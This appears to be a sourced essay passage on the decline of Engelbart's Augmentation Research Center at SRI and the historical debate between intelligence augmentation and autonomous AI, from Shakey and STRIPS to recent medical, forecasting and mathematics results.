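The Journal has no entries about what happened next, so Bardini and Friedewald rely on a 1982 book by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, who retold the episode as fiction with the names changed. In his version, converts to est put pressure on their colleagues until the laboratory broke up. Bardini and Friedewald interpret the story through René Girard's theory of scapegoats, with Engelbart as the last victim. Vallée told Bardini in 1996 that he stood by his account, and other former staff remembered the episode vividly, so est probably did divide the laboratory. But the book is weak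 evidence for anything more specific. Vallée exaggerated, and Girard devised his theory to find real persecution behind exaggerated stories, so anyone applying it here was likely to find some.

Bardini and Friedewald may also take one of the real documents too seriously. In November 1973 the programmer Donald Wallace circulated a memo called "Of Mice and Man," which proposed that Engelbart was deliberately keeping his staff in a state of "creative frustration" to bring about a breakthrough. It recommended inept management and fuzzy goals as tools for the purpose. The memo sounds more like an exasperated employee's joke than the renewal of faith in Engelbart's project that Bardini and Friedewald see in it.

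The genuine memos show that many people at ARC were unhappy with Engelbart's leadership, but not that their discontent closed the laboratory. ARPA kept funding ARC until at least 1974, and new people were still joining, including Jon Postel, later one of the main architects of the internet's protocols.

### The move to Xerox PARC

Xerox had opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) nearby, where Taylor, who had left ARPA, was assembling computer researchers. William English and Jeff Rulifson were among the first to leave ARC for PARC, in 1970 and 1971. SRI's history suggests that after the successful 1968 demonstration, some of the staff found it dull to keep improving NLS or move it to new hardware. Computers cheap enough for one person also seemed to be coming, while Engelbart remained committed to large shared machines.

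At PARC, some of the newcomers wanted to continue NLS on a network of small computers. They lost to colleagues who wanted a separate machine for each user and a simpler programming language. PARC's designers kept the mouse but replaced the handset with an ordinary keyboard. They also moved away from modes, such as the "Delete Word" state that NLS stayed in after a deletion, so that an action would have the same effect whatever the user had done before.

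PARC and Engelbart's group disagreed about how much a user should have to learn. PARC tried to make the computer easy from the start. Engelbart expected people to train, and compared systems that needed no learning to tricycles, which need no balancing but do not take anyone very far. He had some evidence that the handset was easy to master. His children had learned its code in less than a week at age six. An SRI experiment on computer-aided training that used the handset failed because everyone learned so fast, with or without the computer's help, that the experimenters could not detect a difference. Even so, he told the Smithsonian that people had rejected the handset "out of hand" and that PARC had an explicit antipathy to NLS.

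The early departures probably hastened ARC's decline. ARC lost many of the people who had made NLS work, and its technical contribution to the ARPANET fell off in 1972. The later departures were a result of the decline, because by Engelbart's account the main exodus came in 1976, within weeks of SRI's decision to replace him. About fourteen of his people ended up at PARC.

### The loss of funding

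Sources disagree about when ARPA stopped paying. Bardini and Friedewald give 1974. In 1978 Engelbart wrote of twelve years of continuous ARPA funding from 1963, which would mean it ended in 1975. In his later history of the laboratory, he said ARPA and the Air Force gave significant support until 1977, but from 1974 more of it went to applications and to projects that other people had defined. The dates may mark different things, but by all these accounts ARPA's support for Engelbart's own program was ending by the mid-1970s.

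ARC had become hard for SRI to support by other means. Other laboratories could shrink when contracts ran out, but ARC had one long-term program, a large computer system to maintain, and clients who expected it to work every day. In late 1975 Engelbart asked SRI to relax ARC's financial targets so that he could develop ideas that had no sponsor. In effect, the other laboratories in his division would have to subsidize him, and they agreed. But 1976 was a poor year for the whole division, and the full subsidy never arrived. By the end of the year ARC had perhaps fifteen professional staff, plus a smaller group running the NIC.

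Decades later, Engelbart gave another reason in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart*. He said other research groups at SRI had told the institute that microcomputers or artificial intelligence could do his work better. The article says these reviews had cost him all his SRI funding by 1979, but he had already moved to Tymshare by then.

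SRI's history supports the part about microcomputers, since it also describes a split between Engelbart and colleagues who expected small machines to replace time-sharing. The part about AI is harder to confirm. SRI's account attributes the closure to lost sponsors, departing staff and a bad budget, and doesn't mention any rivalry with the AI group. The complaints that Bardini and Friedewald quote from the Journal concern service, leadership and goals. Engelbart's own earlier history lists "other SRI researchers" among seven parties whose differing expectations contributed to the collapse, but it does not single out AI, and he admitted there that he had never understood the dynamics. One circumstantial point in his favor is that SRI chose an AI researcher, Bertram Raphael, to run ARC after him. Some of Engelbart's peers may well have said what he remembered, since he had met the same attitude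 at RAND years before. But there is little evidence that their opinion decided the matter, and the money problems would have been serious without it.

### Tymshare and the NIC

SRI removed Engelbart as director in the fall of 1976, about six weeks after his house burned down. He remembered the managers saying they wanted to get the laboratory going in the right direction. He said they meant to shut it down until he and his colleagues persuaded them that NLS was sturdy enough to sell. SRI advertised for bidders, and in 1977 Tymshare, which already ran the computer for ARC's subscribers, took over the business.

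Tymshare offered to take any staff who wanted to come, and Engelbart went with the system, which the company renamed Augment. It sold Augment as office automation and would not let him talk to the customers. The managers told him that customers who got involved would start asking for changes, which cost money. Engelbart had wanted outside users so that their experience would change the system. In his history he wrote that he could blame only himself, not the market, for its failure to buy something it was not ready for.

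The NIC stayed at SRI and moved into the institute's communications group. No longer tied to NLS research, it became much more like the independent service that Feinler had asked for in 1973. She led it for more than a decade, while it issued names and addresses first for the ARPANET and then the internet. SRI held that role for 21 years in all.

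## The case for autonomous AI and where the two sides disagree

### The 1964 proposal

By the spring of 1964, Engelbart had lost control of his own project. His manager, Roy Amara, belonged to a study group, chaired by Charles Rosen, that was planning another project. Nilsson (1964) presented the group's plan to the Defense Department in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*. Under the plan, SRI would develop machines to "aid or supplant man" in tasks usually thought to require intelligence.

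Nilsson avoided arguing about what intelligence is by defining an intelligent automaton as a machine that acceptably performs tasks that normally need more or less continuous human control. He sorted these tasks by difficulty.

| Difficulty in 1964 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Possible already, or very soon | Rough translation of scientific Russian; checkers; proving theorems in plane geometry |
| Within reach of techniques then in development | Obeying spoken commands in a small vocabulary; controlling a city's traffic; championship chess; robots for the Moon or the ocean floor |
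| Dependent on creativity and intuition | Executive decisions; literary translation; composing music; conceiving physical theories |

The program aimed at the middle row. Nilsson argued that the industrial revolution had given people control of physical energy, and that electronic machinery was starting to do the same for "intellectual energy." An automaton could follow hundreds or thousands of inputs at once, while a person manages five or ten. It could also work for long periods in space or the deep sea, supplied only with energy. This last argument was strong because augmentation has little to offer where nobody can go.

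The group planned to build simplified laboratory models first, to expose the main research problems before spending money on engineering a useful product. One of those problems was getting a machine to set its own intermediate goals. By January 1965 the group was proposing automata for military reconnaissance. But Peter Hart, who worked on the robot, recalled that Rosen's motive was to create a test bed that would combine reasoning, planning, learning, vision and language in one system for the first time (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues' 2017 retrospective, *Shakey*).

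### Shakey on an errand

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a rangefinder on top and bump detectors around the base. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. A radio link connected it to a computer that did nearly all its processing.

The first complete version, from late 1969, planned by proving theorems. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, illustrated the method with an imaginary robot at point A that has to close a window at point B. The program tries to prove that there is a possible state of the world in which the window is closed, and the proof contains the plan, which is to go to B and then shut the window. But the proof fails unless somebody has specified that an open window stays open while the robot crosses the room, which a person would take for granted. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem,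 and it grows quickly as the world gets more complicated.

Richard Fikes and Nilsson found a practical way around it in STRIPS, the planning program in Shakey's second version. Suppose that Shakey is in one room and has to push a box in the next room up against another box. The computer's model of the world already contains statements such as "the box is in room 2" and "the door is open." STRIPS also has a rule for each action, with three parts:

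- **Preconditions** must hold before the action. To go through the door, Shakey has to be in room 1 and the door has to be open.
- **The delete list** contains statements that may stop being true, such as "Shakey is in room 1."
- **The add list** contains statements that become true, such as "Shakey is in room 2."

STRIPS compares the goal with the model and searches for an action that would remove the difference. Pushing the box would do that, but Shakey has to be in the same room as the box, so getting into room 2 becomes another goal and STRIPS puts going through the door first. Anything that isn't on an action's delete list stays in the model, so nobody has to state that boxes stay put when the robot goes through a doorway.

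Shakey then has to get through the door. For this, the programmers wrote a short table of conditions and actions, which appears here in plain words.

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Shakey is in front of the door, and it is open | Go through |
| Shakey is near the door, and it is open | Line up with the door |
| Shakey is near the door, and its state is unknown | Take a picture of the door |
| The door is closed | Stop and report failure |
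| None of the above | Go to a point near the door |

The program reads down the table to the first true condition, carries out the action beside it, and starts again from the top, so if Shakey drifts out of line, the program lines it up again.

Another program, PLANEX, monitored the plan as a whole. If something went wrong, it made a new plan from that point and reused whatever it could of the old one. If Shakey was closer to the goal than expected, PLANEX skipped the unnecessary steps. The first version had no such check. Raphael wrote that a long plan then had almost no chance of success, even if it was essentially correct, because one small slip would ruin every step after it.

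Shakey did all this in half a dozen rooms that the team had prepared. They painted the boxes so that the edges would show up on a low-resolution camera, and used dark baseboards to help the computer correct its estimate of the robot's position. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) described its ability to perceive and model its surroundings as limited. Bill Duvall, a programmer on the project, was disappointed that it stood motionless for minutes before moving and often broke down or drained its batteries, according to *The Transhuman Condition* (Markoff, 2015). Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, guessed that Shakey never covered a kilometer in total, whereas three robots at Carnegie Mellon University had together covered a thousand kilometers by November 2014.

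Hart conceded that Shakey fell short of the original aims, but the methods developed for it were much more successful than the robot itself. Most modern planning programs use STRIPS rules or rules derived from them. Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael also devised A*, which finds the shortest route without searching more alternatives than it needs to. Most map software uses some version of it.

Work on Shakey ended in 1972 because ARPA had shifted its interest from robots to speech recognition and programs that stored expert knowledge. The AI group followed the funding into both fields and did well there. Engelbart's laboratory could not adapt in the same way when its own funding ran out.

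### What to do until machines are smart enough

The AI researchers also argued that smart enough machines would make special tools for people unnecessary. Engelbart had encountered this argument against augmentation in Allen Newell's group at RAND. The wording is Engelbart's paraphrase, from a 1987 interview with the Stanford Oral History Project, and Newell might have put it more carefully. The objection is still serious, because a tool that helps people do a job is a poor investment if a machine will soon do the job better than any person.

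The weak point in Newell's argument is the claim that machines would soon think on their own. Licklider had accepted most of Newell's premise before he went to ARPA. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he wrote that a partnership of people and computers was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. But he expected a "fairly long interim" in which the partnership would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

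Licklider also had some evidence that the partnership would be worth having. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved. He admitted that one man's record of his own time proves little about anyone else, but most researchers would recognize the description.

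Licklider had the stronger argument. In 1987 Engelbart could still say that AI had yet to prove itself in the world, so the interim lasted much longer than the Air Force group expected. But Newell's objection gets stronger as machines improve, and Licklider himself wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years."

### How sharp was the divide?

Markoff, a technology reporter, describes two engineering communities, one working on artificial intelligence (AI) and the other on intelligence augmentation (IA). He says they differ in ethics as well as methods, because the AI community tends to design people out of systems and the IA community designs them in. In a 2016 Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, he traced the split to Engelbart and John McCarthy. McCarthy had set up an AI laboratory at Stanford and thought a working artificial intelligence might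 take a decade.

Some of the people involved were hostile to each other. When Engelbart demonstrated his project at MIT, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky complained that Engelbart was wasting research money on a glorified word processor. In a better-known but less reliable story, Minsky announced that he would make machines intelligent and conscious, and Engelbart asked what he was going to do for the people. Kevin Kelly, whom Markoff quotes, says only that the two are "reputed" to have had this conversation at MIT in the 1950s, when Engelbart was still looking for a way to start his work in California.

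At SRI, the two programs were closer than the contrast with McCarthy suggests. Rosen's group was just down the hall from Engelbart's laboratory, and Duvall left Shakey to work for Engelbart. Jeff Rulifson, who presented the NLS software in the 1968 demonstration, worked in both groups. *Celebrating the 35th anniversary of Doug's 1962 Framework* lists him in Engelbart's original management team, and Nilsson's history of the AI center includes him at the center. Both laboratories used an SDS 940 and later moved to a PDP-10.

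Their written aims overlapped too. One of the 1964 proposal's three long-range goals was to help people do a broad range of tasks faster and more accurately than they could alone. Nilsson imagined automata and people "linked together" in one system, and wrote that "machine augmentation" of human creativity could revolutionize society. In December 1960, Engelbart wrote an abstract for a conference talk the following May. MouseSite's *Engelbart Papers*, an annotated guide to his archive, summarizes the abstract as proposing a system in which people and successive generations of intelligent machines would improve each other's capabilities.

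Engelbart and Rosen's group disagreed about whether to work first on intelligent machines or on helping people, and about what to count as success. Neither side objected to the other's goal in itself. Markoff's distinction works better for particular uses of a technology than for whole laboratories or companies. He classes Google's driverless car as pure AI, but its original search method as augmentation, because the method pooled human judgments about which pages were valuable.

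### Does a person still help once the machine is capable?

Licklider had noticed that the operators in some military control systems were there "more to help than to be helped," mainly doing what engineers had failed to automate. If that is all people contribute, they are needed only until engineers automate the remaining tasks. The case for augmentation depends on the stronger claim that a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone.

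Medicine offers some of the best recent evidence, though it doesn't quite answer this question. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%, and the AI group did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had also shown a 44% drop in radiologists' reading work, according to ecancer's report on the trial (January 2026).

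In this trial, augmentation worked roughly as Engelbart hoped, on a task that matters and with a comparison group, which his own laboratory never had. But the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It shows that AI helped the radiologists, but not whether radiologists using AI did better than AI would have done alone.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compares the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These results favor Newell, at least for diagnosis on paper. They don't measure how well a physician would do working with MAI-DxO, and a simulated patient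 can't be frightened, leave something out or refuse a test.

Hurricane forecasting comes closer to comparing people who use machines with a machine alone. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many computer models before issuing an official forecast, and the center ranks Google DeepMind's AI model among its best tools, according to AFP (November 2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that through September 6 DeepMind's model alone had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and storms' strength about equally well.

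That is only part of one season, but it counts against the idea that adding an expert always helps. On a narrow question with a clear score, the expert may now make the answer worse by overruling the machine. The case for keeping people is stronger in the rest of the job, such as deciding whether to evacuate a city, which a track forecast doesn't settle. Licklider expected people to choose the goals, judge the results and deal with situations so unusual that nobody had programmed for them. He pointed out that such situations are common when taken together.

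### Answers or understanding

Engelbart defined augmentation as helping people to understand *or* solve complex problems. He could group the two together because, in 1962, hardly anyone could solve a hard problem without coming to understand it. Nilsson's definition of an automaton required only acceptable performance. Machines that met it could separate solving a problem from understanding it, and they have now done so in mathematics.

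Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). The 25 signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding.

The complaint is fair for mathematics, since most people have no practical use for the answer to a famous conjecture, and mathematicians valued the old proofs largely for their ideas. It applies less well to other work. A patient is better off with the right diagnosis than with a wrong one that the doctor understands better. Many of the problems Engelbart cared about, such as hunger and disease, are of this kind.

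But understanding also has a practical use, since people need it to decide what to do next. Licklider quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the real question is "What is the question?" In the Robohub interview, Markoff gives the example of Toyota, which had been moving toward fully automated assembly lines but began putting skilled workers back. An automated line may be very reliable, but it doesn't improve, while the workers know the process well enough to suggest changes. This argument would be much weaker if machines also became better at finding improvements.

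Human understanding can also start from an AI solution. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. Engelbart would probably have approved of the simplifying and clarifying, although he had expected the computer to do the clerical work.

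### Who should adapt to whom?

Engelbart expected people to train to use powerful tools. He told the Smithsonian that other researchers found NLS too complex and were moving to menus. He answered that people can learn to skateboard or ride a bicycle backwards, skills nobody would have guessed from looking at the human body. He saw no reason to think the usual ways of handling symbols were any closer to the limit of what people could learn.

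The AI group wanted the machine to do more of the adapting. The first Shakey took typed commands in a small part of ordinary English, which a program translated into logic. By early 1972 SRI was starting work on speech, and Raphael hoped people would eventually direct the robot through a microphone and perhaps hold a conversation with it.

Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought from a company that grew out of SRI, can be linked to both traditions. SRI presents it as a continuation of Engelbart's work, while Markoff calls it a distant descendant of Shakey. Siri's purpose supports SRI's view, since it exists to help the person using it, and Markoff reports that two of its creators, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber, see Engelbart as their hero. But the way people use Siri is much closer to Raphael's microphone, since a new user simply asks for something.

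Current agents go further because they carry out whole tasks. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, Fortune, December 2026). Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). NLS never had nearly that many users, and neither would a product that people had to start learning with five hours of handset practice.

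But Engelbart's argument was about how much people could eventually do, and the number of accounts doesn't measure that. One recent figure fits his view that new equipment achieves little by itself. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though the technology had improved a great deal. Companies may be using new tools in old ways, as Engelbart would have predicted. They may also be at an early stage, or competition may be forcing them to pass the gains on to customers. A better test would give the same agents to two groups of workers and train only one group to reorganize its work around them.
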